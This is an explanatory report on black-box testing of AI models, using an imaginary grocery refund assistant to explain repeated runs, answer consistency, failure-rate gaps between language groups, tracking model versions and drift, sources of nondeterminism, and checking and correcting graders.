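# Black-box testing of AI models: repeated runs, answer consistency and failure rates by group

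## What black-box testing is and the three things it measures

Black-box testing of an AI system means sending it inputs and judging it by its outputs alone. The tester does not see the system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity or its training data. Anyone who can type into a chatbot, or submit applications to an automated hiring tool and read the scores, has this kind of access. Auditors, journalists, researchers and regulators use black-box testing to find out how often a system fails, whether its answers agree when they should, and whether it fails more often for some groups of people than for others.

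### Black-box access and the alternatives

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from three other kinds. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, often the probabilities showing how likely each possible next word was before the model picked one. White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights, and lets the auditor train the model further to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers information about the development process, including documentation, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

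Each kind of access permits different work. An auditor who can only query the model can run a test set or try hostile prompts by hand. Tracing a behaviour to a mechanism inside the network requires weights and activations, and looking for faults in the training data requires the data itself. An auditor with outside-the-box access could read every document a developer holds and still be unable to run the system, so this access is not a stronger version of the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor who holds the weights to someone who may also inspect every component.

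A black-box tester can't see output probabilities, so they have to estimate how likely an answer is by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. A grey-box tester can sometimes read the probability directly.

### One question, asked ten times

An imaginary assistant handles complaints for an online grocer. A customer writes that a delivery came two days late and the fish in it had spoiled, and asks for a refund. The customer is entitled to one under the grocer's policy. A tester sends the same message ten times, each time in a new conversation. The assistant grants the refund seven times and refuses it three times.

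The message is a *case*, one input or task in a test set. Each of the ten attempts is a *run*. The *grader* decides whether a run succeeded. Here it is a simple rule that looks for a granted refund in the reply, but it can also be a person or a second AI model. This case failed in 3 of its 10 runs, so its *failure rate* is 30%. The failure rate of a whole test set is the average over its cases. These terms vary. For example, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a case a "task" and a run a "trial".

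The same guide distinguishes what a system reports from what it has done. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, a system can promise a refund without issuing it, and an outside tester who cannot see the grocer's accounts may only be able to grade the promise.

The tester ran the case ten times because language models usually draw each next word at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same input can lead to different replies. After a single run, the assistant would have had about a 70% chance of looking faultless and about a 30% chance of looking broken. Differences in outcome between runs of the same case are called *within-case variation*. The true success rate can also differ from one case to another, which is called *between-case variation*. Anthropic gives the example of an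 agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

### How often, how steadily, and for whom

*Consistency* is agreement between the assistant's answers to the same input, or to inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as two wordings of one complaint. The failure rate does not measure this. One simple measure is the share of pairs of runs whose answers match. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Both replies grant the refund in 21 pairs and refuse it in 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%.

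One customer's case also can't show whether the assistant fails some groups more often than others, so the tester needs cases from different groups. Suppose the tester writes twenty cases, ten from customers using their first language and ten from customers using their second. Every customer deserves a refund, and the tester runs each case ten times. The four imaginary assistants below all have a failure rate of 30%.

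| How the assistant behaves | Failure rate, first language | Failure rate, second language | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses every customer in 3 runs of 10 | 30% | 30% | 53% |
| B: always refuses the same 3 customers in each group | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| C: always refuses the same 6 second-language customers | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| D: refuses every second-language customer in 6 runs of 10 | 0% | 60% | 73% |

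A customer whom assistant A turns away can ask again and will probably get the money, but asking assistant B again won't change the answer. Assistant C also gives the same answer every time, and it has a *group gap*, the difference in an error rate between two groups, of 60 percentage points. Assistant D has the same gap, but its answer to a second-language customer can change between attempts, while a second-language customer whom C refuses will be refused every time. Reporting only the 30% figure would hide these differences between the four assistants.

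The gap might arise because second-language customers happen to send harder complaints. A tester who suspects this can run a matched test, which sends the same case several times and changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name. How much inconsistency users can tolerate depends on the job. For customer-facing agents, Anthropic recommends looking at pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed, because customers expect the agent to work every time.

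### Where the method comes from

Giving the same test twice is a practice from psychology. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω*, credit Charles Spearman with the first formal account of reliability, in 1904. Spearman treated an observed score as a true score plus an error, and defined reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that is not error: 1 − (error variance ÷ observed variance). Perhaps the most obvious way to estimate it is to give the same people the same test again and correlate the two sets of scores. In one Scottish study, the scores of people who took an ability test at 11 and again at 80 correlated at 0.66. An old objection is that people remember the first sitting. A tester of an AI system can mostly avoid this by opening a new conversation for each run, provided the product keeps no memory between conversations. The test-retest design therefore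 carries over to AI, but Spearman's coefficient is harder to apply. It compares error with the spread between people, so it rises when the people tested differ more, and a tester with a single assistant has no such spread. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, identifies random sampling from a model as the closest analogue to the error between test and retest. It also warns against confusing reliability with accuracy, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable. Assistants B and C are likewise consistent without being accurate.

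Software engineers began repeating test runs because of "flaky" tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed the code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 651 academic and trade articles on the subject and cites a report from Google that about 16% of its tests were flaky. Engineers often suspect the test itself, but sometimes the fault is in the program. With an AI system, the variation is usually a property of the product, so testers measure it. Software testers alter inputs for a different reason. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from the problem that testers often have no independent way of knowing the right answer. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest one. But a tester can swap the start and the destination and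 run the program again, and if the two distances differ, the program has an error. This check works only if the shortest distance should be the same in both directions, which may not be true in a network of one-way streets. Similarly, a tester who rewords a complaint needs to know that the change should make no difference.

Comparison between groups is modeled on field experiments on discrimination. *Measuring Hiring Discrimination* (Zschirnt, 2016) reports that the British research office Political and Economic Planning ran the first such study in 1967, sending testers in person to firms that had already drawn complaints. Critics objected that it had only 40 cases and that no two testers match exactly, and in 1970 Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the testers with written applications. Experiments were needed because a rejected applicant cannot see how the employer treated anyone else.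 Asking employers did not help much either. In a study published in 1981, employers whose handling of applications had shown discrimination stated in a questionnaire that they treated all applicants equally. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts that in the United States, the federal housing department sponsored large in-person audits in the 1970s, and researchers later moved to fictitious applications because these gave them more control and greater scale. The automated version is the "sock puppet" audit, in which a program impersonates users of a platform. Vecchione and colleagues add that "algorithmic audit" now also covers much that is not an experiment, including plain comparisons of error rates between groups.

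### Why outsiders use it

Many outsiders use black-box testing because they have no other access to the model. Some never tell the company that they are testing its product. Cen and Alur make the stronger claim that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have, including those invited by a company or regulator.

Their main argument is that only access to the finished model shows how that model behaves. Black-box access is the weakest form of such access. An auditor might instead receive the training data, a description of the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights. Any of these can expose a problem. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content, and an early look at the formula might have led the company to question it. But the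 same data, procedure or architecture can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness.

This weakness also makes black-box testing practical, because the company does not have to hand over trade secrets or personal data. The auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, before release if the developer allows it, and can reuse a test on a redesigned or competing product as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. The tests are also easy to repeat. Cen and Alur point out that auditing a firm's human recruiters in the same way would require assembling everyone involved in hiring and giving them all a set of applications, and that the recruiters might behave better than usual during the audit.

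New York City's Local Law 144 shows why an auditor may need to run a tool directly. The law requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally using records of past use. The city's rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so an employer that never collected this information can have thousands of records that are of little use for the audit. The rules then allow test data, but the auditor must be able to run the tool on them.

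Black-box results reliably show how a system behaves in practice only if the tester reaches the same system as everyone else and it responds to the tester as it does to other users. Cen and Alur write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behavior in practice, but they also list manipulation by developers among the open problems. Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, note that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The case for black-box access as a minimum still stands, because an auditor who has only documents is in an even worse position.

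### The order of the work

Because of this condition, testers first record exactly which system they are testing, including its version and settings. They then define failure and check that the grader applies the definition correctly. Anthropic suggests the standard that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run. It also warns that when a capable model fails a task in all of many runs, the problem is more often with the task than with the model.

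The tester needs to do this before choosing how many cases to write and how many times to run each. After the runs, the tester summarises successes and failures, measures whether the answers agree, and compares error rates between groups. If group membership itself may be changing the answers, the tester then runs matched tests. A system like assistant A will sometimes grant one customer's refund and refuse another's identical request by chance, so the tester has to distinguish unequal treatment from unstable answers. Finally, the tester considers what testing from the outside could have missed, compares the results with a pass mark, and reports them. The tester should set the pass mark before the first run so that the results can't influence it.

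## Recording exactly which system is being tested

The grocer's assistant refused a valid refund in 3 runs of 10. If the tester counts 5 refusals in 10 a month later, the difference may be due to chance, or the assistant may have changed. To find out, the tester needs a record of what they tested the first time.

Few companies train the models their products use. The grocer probably rents a language model from a provider and reaches it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The address that receives the requests is the *endpoint*. The grocer then adds a *system prompt* (standing instructions that customers do not see) and perhaps a tool for looking up orders. Any of these can change while the product's name stays the same.

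### What to write down

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full name requested, including any date in it, and the name that comes back with each response |
| Route | Consumer app, the provider's own API, a cloud host or a reseller |
| System prompt | The exact text, or a note that it is hidden |
| Sampling settings | Every value sent, and which settings the model ignores or refuses |
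| Reasoning setting | How much work the model may do before it answers |
| Tools | Which tools the system can use, and what each tool returned in each run |
| Memory | Whether the product remembers earlier conversations, and whether each run began a new one |
| Time and place | The time of every run, and the region of the account and, if known, of the server |

Testers can easily forget to save the model name returned with each response. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave language models a startup pitch and asked whether they would invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed between requests. Facchini did not save the returned model names in the first round, in September 2025. A year later, Facchini had to use the old code and billing records to work out which models had answered, and OpenAI's billing history no longer went back far enough.

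The returned model name is not always enough either. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name still worked, and Facchini found the change in Google's changelog but not in the model's responses. A dated copy of the provider's changelog is therefore worth saving with the results.

The system may not use the settings that the tester sends. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of its own reasoning settings on newer Claude models, so the same request could set a different amount of reasoning after that date. Some resellers change the reasoning setting without telling anyone. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested whether seven commercial resellers gave better answers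 when a customer paid for more reasoning, and six failed on at least one model.

Someone testing a consumer app can't see most of the items in the table, so they should record what they can and mark the rest as unknown. Their results then apply to the app as it was on the test dates, and provide little evidence about the underlying model in other products.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

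A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The model then computes the next scores from the text so far, including that token, so one different draw early on can change everything after it.

The *temperature* setting controls how much the draw favours the leading token. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

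*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the refund depends on a single token, with a score of 2.00 for "Yes" and 1.15 for "Sorry". At temperature 1 the customer gets the refund 70% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 85%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. The failure rate falls from 30% to almost zero with the same model. If "Sorry" had scored slightly higher than "Yes", a low enough temperature would have made the assistant refuse nearly every time.

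Testers sometimes choose a low temperature to get rid of noise, but they may then be measuring a system that no customer uses. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning that lowering the temperature can bias a score. Testers should use the product's normal settings to estimate how often customers encounter a failure.

At temperature 0 the server picks the token with the highest score. In theory this removes all randomness, but in practice replies still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

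Thinking Machines Lab argues that results change from one run to the next mainly because of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. A different size can make the software split up its sums differently, which changes the rounding and shifts the scores very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can change which one scores higher. Many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) for finishing in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

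The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so replies can differ in wording and still get the same grade. After the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. That software is slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

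Hardware can also affect the results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across several GPU types and batch sizes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed noticeably. The 70% chance of a refund is in that range.

Systems that use tools can also vary because a search may return new results or a command may time out. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that scores varied even at temperature 0. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions. A tester who has saved what each tool returned can check whether a tool caused the runs to diverge.

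As of late 2026, providers of hosted models do not promise identical replies to repeated requests. OpenAI has offered a *seed*, a number meant to fix the random draws, but promises only to try to make replies repeatable. It also returns a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed has no effect on how requests are batched or numbers are rounded. According to a post on OpenAI's user forum, the company's newer Responses API does not accept a seed. Anthropic tells developers that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

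Testers who run an open-weight model on their own machines have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source model server. According to *GYROval*, deterministic serving reduces throughput by roughly a third. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes using it only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. Deterministic serving is useful for tracking down bugs, but it hides the variation customers would see in a product that samples at random.

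### Changes behind an unchanged name

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of unannounced change. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance with a new safety filter. In *product drift*, the same name now refers to a different model.

Of the four models in Facchini's first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available by the same route a year later, when Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The model favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in September 2025 and by 0.37 a year later. Its preference for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, but no single effect passed the study's strictest test. This is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence for any particular shift. Facchini repeated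 the experiment five weeks later, and the results barely changed. It is impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had changed the servers or replaced the model.

Some changes are public but easy to miss. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 list three existing models whose text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as AI-written. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing from requests that set an unusual temperature, so a tester who sets one might receive slightly different text than an ordinary user would.

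A model can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third could make the software drop the most probable token.

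Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside tester could easily have missed it too. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and each request is independent, a tester who sends 50 has a 67% chance of never reaching that server (0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67). In practice, the requests were not fully independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others. The misrouting rate also depended on how users accessed Claude, and it peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service.

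### Testing whether the system has changed

To detect such changes, the tester picks a few reference prompts, sends each one many times at the start and saves the replies. Later they send the same prompts with the same settings and use a *two-sample test* to check whether both sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source.

Suppose the tester sends the spoiled-fish complaint 100 times in March and 100 times in April:

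| | Refund granted | Refund refused |
|---|---|---|
| March | 70 | 30 |
| April | 54 | 46 |

If nothing has changed, the month on each reply is an arbitrary label. The tester can therefore pool all 200 replies, split them at random into two sets of 100, and repeat this thousands of times. A difference of 16 refunds or more appears in about 3% of these splits, which is fairly good evidence of a change. With only ten runs a month, a fall from 7 refunds to 5 would be very weak evidence, because random splits produce a difference at least that large about 65% of the time.

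Counting refunds misses any change that leaves the count the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full text of the replies instead. Its best test lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. It then adds the average number of matches within the old set to the average within the new set, and subtracts twice the average between the sets. The result is close to zero if the two sources are the same, and shuffling the labels again gives a p-value. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. The alterations included watermarks and *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had released.

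A flagged difference does not always matter to users. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance in text and the difference in accuracy on a coding test. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *API-TAIL* to tolerate the many legitimate ways that honest providers serve the same model. Conversely, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, address the risk that providers recognise a test and answer it differently.

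Newer methods cost much less. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. They send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the near-tie, so a few tokens are enough to detect it. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI, one of the hosts, confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected one of the eight to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method depends on a very low temperature, though, so it is probably less useful for models that ignore that setting.

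A daily test for changes at the usual 5% threshold will raise one or two false alarms a month even if nothing changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods from industrial monitoring that limit false alarms over the whole period. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which samples an endpoint every few hours and adds up the evidence before it reports a change.

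### Mixing the conditions that will be compared

Suppose the tester runs all the first-language complaints on Monday and all the second-language complaints on Tuesday. The assistant normally fails on 30% of complaints from each group, but on Tuesday a server fault raises this to 45%. The tester will report a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups, when the fault caused all of it. If they had mixed the two kinds evenly across both days, both groups would have shown a failure rate of about 37.5%.

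Results can shift considerably from one date to another. On four dates, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of problem to measure how much more accurate one model was with a high reasoning setting than with a low one. The difference ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. In their own test, they therefore send each problem at both settings, one straight after the other, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. Facchini ran six startup pitches in a fixed order and so could not separate the effect of a pitch from the effect of a change during the run.

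The simplest remedy is to shuffle all the planned runs into one list and work through it in a single day, starting a new conversation for each run. Shuffling protects the comparison between groups, but it doesn't correct the failure rates themselves, which in the example are too high for both groups. The tester may notice the fault by sending the reference prompts at the start, middle and end of the day.

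## Defining failure and checking the grader

A tester can't count how often the grocer's assistant "handles complaints badly" without first defining what that means. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to write a precise definition of what they are measuring and what they are leaving out before they run anything. For the grocer, a run might count as a failure if a customer entitled to a refund under the written policy has not been granted one when the conversation ends.

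### From a concern to a scoring rule

Some runs will still be hard to classify, so the tester should settle these in advance:

| What happens in the run | Treatment when measuring service to customers |
|---|---|
| The assistant declines to discuss the complaint | Failure, labelled "refusal" |
| The assistant refunds half the money owed | Failure, labelled "partial" |
| No reply arrives within the time limit | Failure, labelled "timeout" |
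| The tester's own account runs out of credit | Not a valid run, so repeat it |

The labels matter because the rule for what counts as a failure may depend on the question being asked. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute that counted refusals as failures and so underestimated what the models could do. For the refund requests here, a refusal is a failure, because the model's ability to grant a refund doesn't help a customer who is refused one.

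How a tester grades partial answers can change results a great deal. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-ran a benchmark's own grading code on the saved work of five AI agents. On 97 tasks, the recheck disagreed with the recorded result 35 to 47 times per agent. Most of these disagreements arose only because the benchmark gave credit for partial work and the recheck required a complete pass. If a time limit cuts off many runs, a slightly faster system can look much more accurate, so the tester should set the limit at roughly the time a customer would wait.

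Tests should record how severe each failure is, as well as how often failures happen. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors by airline booking agents, including a $200 refund where $100 was due and a $2,010 charge to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Each counts as one failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the breach is. They give the worst breach in each run a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and average the weights over the runs that had a breach. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a single risk figure, but very different assistants can get the same one. An assistant with minor breaches (weight 0.25) in 20% of runs and one with grave breaches (weight 1) in 5% both score 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their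 overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide rare but very harmful failures.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, offers a useful model for recording errors in longer conversations. For each error, it records who was responsible, the type, the severity and the turn at which it happened. Some errors may be the simulated customer's fault, and these should not count against the assistant.

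### Runs that break for outside reasons

Sediqin and colleagues ran each task five times. Before judging whether the results were stable, they excluded runs with infrastructure failures so that the results would reflect the agent and not the test equipment. They identified these failures by checking how each run ended, the text of its log and its usage counters. Signs of failure included exhausted credit, a dead sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent works) and zero tool calls.

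This is clearly right for exhausted credit, which is the tester's problem. The other signs are harder to judge. If the product uses the same kind of sandbox for its customers, some of them will also get a dead one. Zero tool calls may mean that the connection failed, or that the assistant answered without looking up the order, which is a real failure. An outside tester often sees only an error message or no response, and can't tell what caused it.

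Suppose 20 of 200 runs time out and 9 of the other 180 wrongly refuse a refund. The failure rate is 5% if timeouts are excluded and 14.5% if they count as failures. The tester should report both, because the lower rate describes the assistant's decisions and the higher one describes the service customers get. They should also count the excluded runs in each group. If second-language customers write longer messages and these time out more often, excluding timeouts will hide part of a real gap between groups.

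Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20% and compared models' success with and without these faults. Most did nearly as well with them. An assistant that gives up after one failed lookup therefore has a weakness that many others lack, and a tester who discards runs with failed lookups will miss it.

It is safer to exclude tasks before the system under test has run. *Veritas* (2026), which builds and checks graders for agent tasks, runs each task's official tests on the task's reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the reference solution failed in this setup on 22 of 66 tasks. Another 10 tasks gave no verdict, and one would not build. Dropping these 33 tasks can't have been meant to favor a particular agent, but it removed half the benchmark.

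### Rules, people and models as graders

*Exact matching* compares the output with a stored answer, or the final state of a database with the expected one. It costs little to run and gives consistent results. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the grading code five times on the same outputs, each of the 108 tasks got the same verdict every time. But exact matching can reject good work in an unexpected form, such as the right values saved as "result.csv" when the grader expects "results.csv". On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Kirgis and colleagues report that an overly strict numerical tolerance understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. For the grocer, a rule that searches for the word "refund" would fail a reply promising "your money back" and pass one saying "we cannot refund you".

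Human graders can understand any wording, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. To handle disagreement, the tester can have several people grade each run separately and take the majority verdict. A model used as a grader, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", can also handle free wording and can grade far more runs, but it makes errors and may give a different verdict if it grades the same run again. The International Network advises checking model graders against human verdicts on a representative sample. The tester can also divide the work, using a rule to check whether the refund was issued and a model to check whether the explanation was accurate.

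A tester can check any grader on runs whose correct verdict is already known. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit office documents, reports a manual audit of 128 grader decisions, which confirmed 122 and found three false passes and three false fails. The project also planted 180 errors, five kinds in each of 36 tasks, and the grader caught 174. It caught every deleted file but only 33 of 36 faults in a document's internal structure, so the overall catch rate depends on which errors the tester plants.

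An even simpler check is to grade a run that does nothing. *Veritas* found that such a run would pass 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tests, because the correct solution makes no change to the database. The grocer's test would have the same flaw if it included customers who are not owed a refund and checked only that no money had moved, since an assistant that never replied would pass those cases.

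### Faulty answer keys

A grader that applies its rule correctly can still give the wrong result if the answer key is wrong. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer, and the grader compares the final database with an answer key. Rabanser and colleagues report that in 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the same tasks before they knew of that result and counted 25 as faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth in the key that did not match the one in the system. Removing these 25 tasks roughly doubled the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts. The two teams agreed on only 20 faulty tasks, so one careful review will probably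 miss some faults or flag some sound tasks.

To find suspect tasks, Kirgis and colleagues looked for those that almost every agent failed and those on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then instructed two models to check only the failed runs against the policy and the answer key. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 that the team confirmed by hand, so it is useful for initial screening but not for the final decision. This review can find good work that was wrongly failed, but a tester should also read some of the passing runs to look for bad work that was wrongly passed.

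### Correcting the failure rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it catches, and *specificity* is the share of good runs that it passes. The observed failure rate mixes real failures that the grader caught with good runs that it wrongly failed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

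true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The paper measures the share of correct answers instead of failures, so its "sensitivity" is what this report calls specificity, and vice versa.

To find the two numbers, people grade a sample of runs that the grader has also graded. An overall agreement rate is not enough, because sensitivity also depends on how many real failures are in the sample. Three false passes among the 128 audited decisions in *DocOps* would mean a sensitivity of 95% if 64 of the decisions concerned real failures, but 70% if only 10 did.

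The correction also adds uncertainty. Let *p* be the observed rate over *n* independent runs and *f* the corrected rate. People have confirmed *a* real failures, which give a sensitivity of *s*, and *b* good runs, which give a specificity of *c*. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error from Lee and colleagues is then

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *f*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*a* + (1 − *f*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*b* ] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

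When failures are rare, (1 − *f*)² is far larger than *f*², so people should spend most of their effort checking good runs. If the true failure rate is 5% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, then with 100 confirmed failures and 100 confirmed good runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0% to 10%, however many runs the grader scores. With 1,000 confirmed good runs instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 3.5% to 6.5%.

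### When the grader creates a group gap

Now suppose the assistant fails first-language and second-language customers equally often, but the grader wrongly fails more good runs in the second group.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Real failures caught, as a share of all runs | 4.5% | 4.5% |
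| Good runs wrongly failed, as a share of all runs | 4.75% | 9.5% |
| Observed failure rate | 9.25% | 14% |

The measured gap of 4.75 percentage points comes entirely from the grader's errors. Correcting each group's failure rate with the grader's specificity for that group gives 5% for both. Using the average specificity of 92.5% for both groups gives 2.1% and 7.9%, a wider gap than before the correction.

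Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one model grader's raw verdicts showed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide, because the grader was too weak. Its sensitivity and specificity on Gemma 3's answers added up to only 1.09, and random guessing would give 1. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average human verdict and uses the grader only to adjust it. It correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Lee and colleagues show that their correction can still work when the mix of cases changes, but only if the grader's errors depend only on whether the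 answer is correct. A grader whose errors also depend on dialect or language does not meet this condition.

There is good evidence that some graders react to dialect and non-native phrasing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) found that model graders marked down non-native phrasing in student work even when told not to let style affect the score. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score replies during the training of other models, matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

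*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier as graders. Each model graded the same reference answers in up to about 19 languages per task, with 25 languages across all tasks. Every answer was supposed to be correct, so each rejection was a false fail. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers to reading questions but 66% of the summaries. The models' verdicts on the same content often differed between languages, especially those with little training data. These models are now old, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which graders agreed less with people in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi.

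Comparing the grader with human verdicts may not expose this bias. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) reports that native speakers rated non-native writing lower on all three qualities tested, and that six models largely reproduced the pattern. If the people who check the grader share its bias, they will agree with it, and the measured specificity will look fine for both groups.

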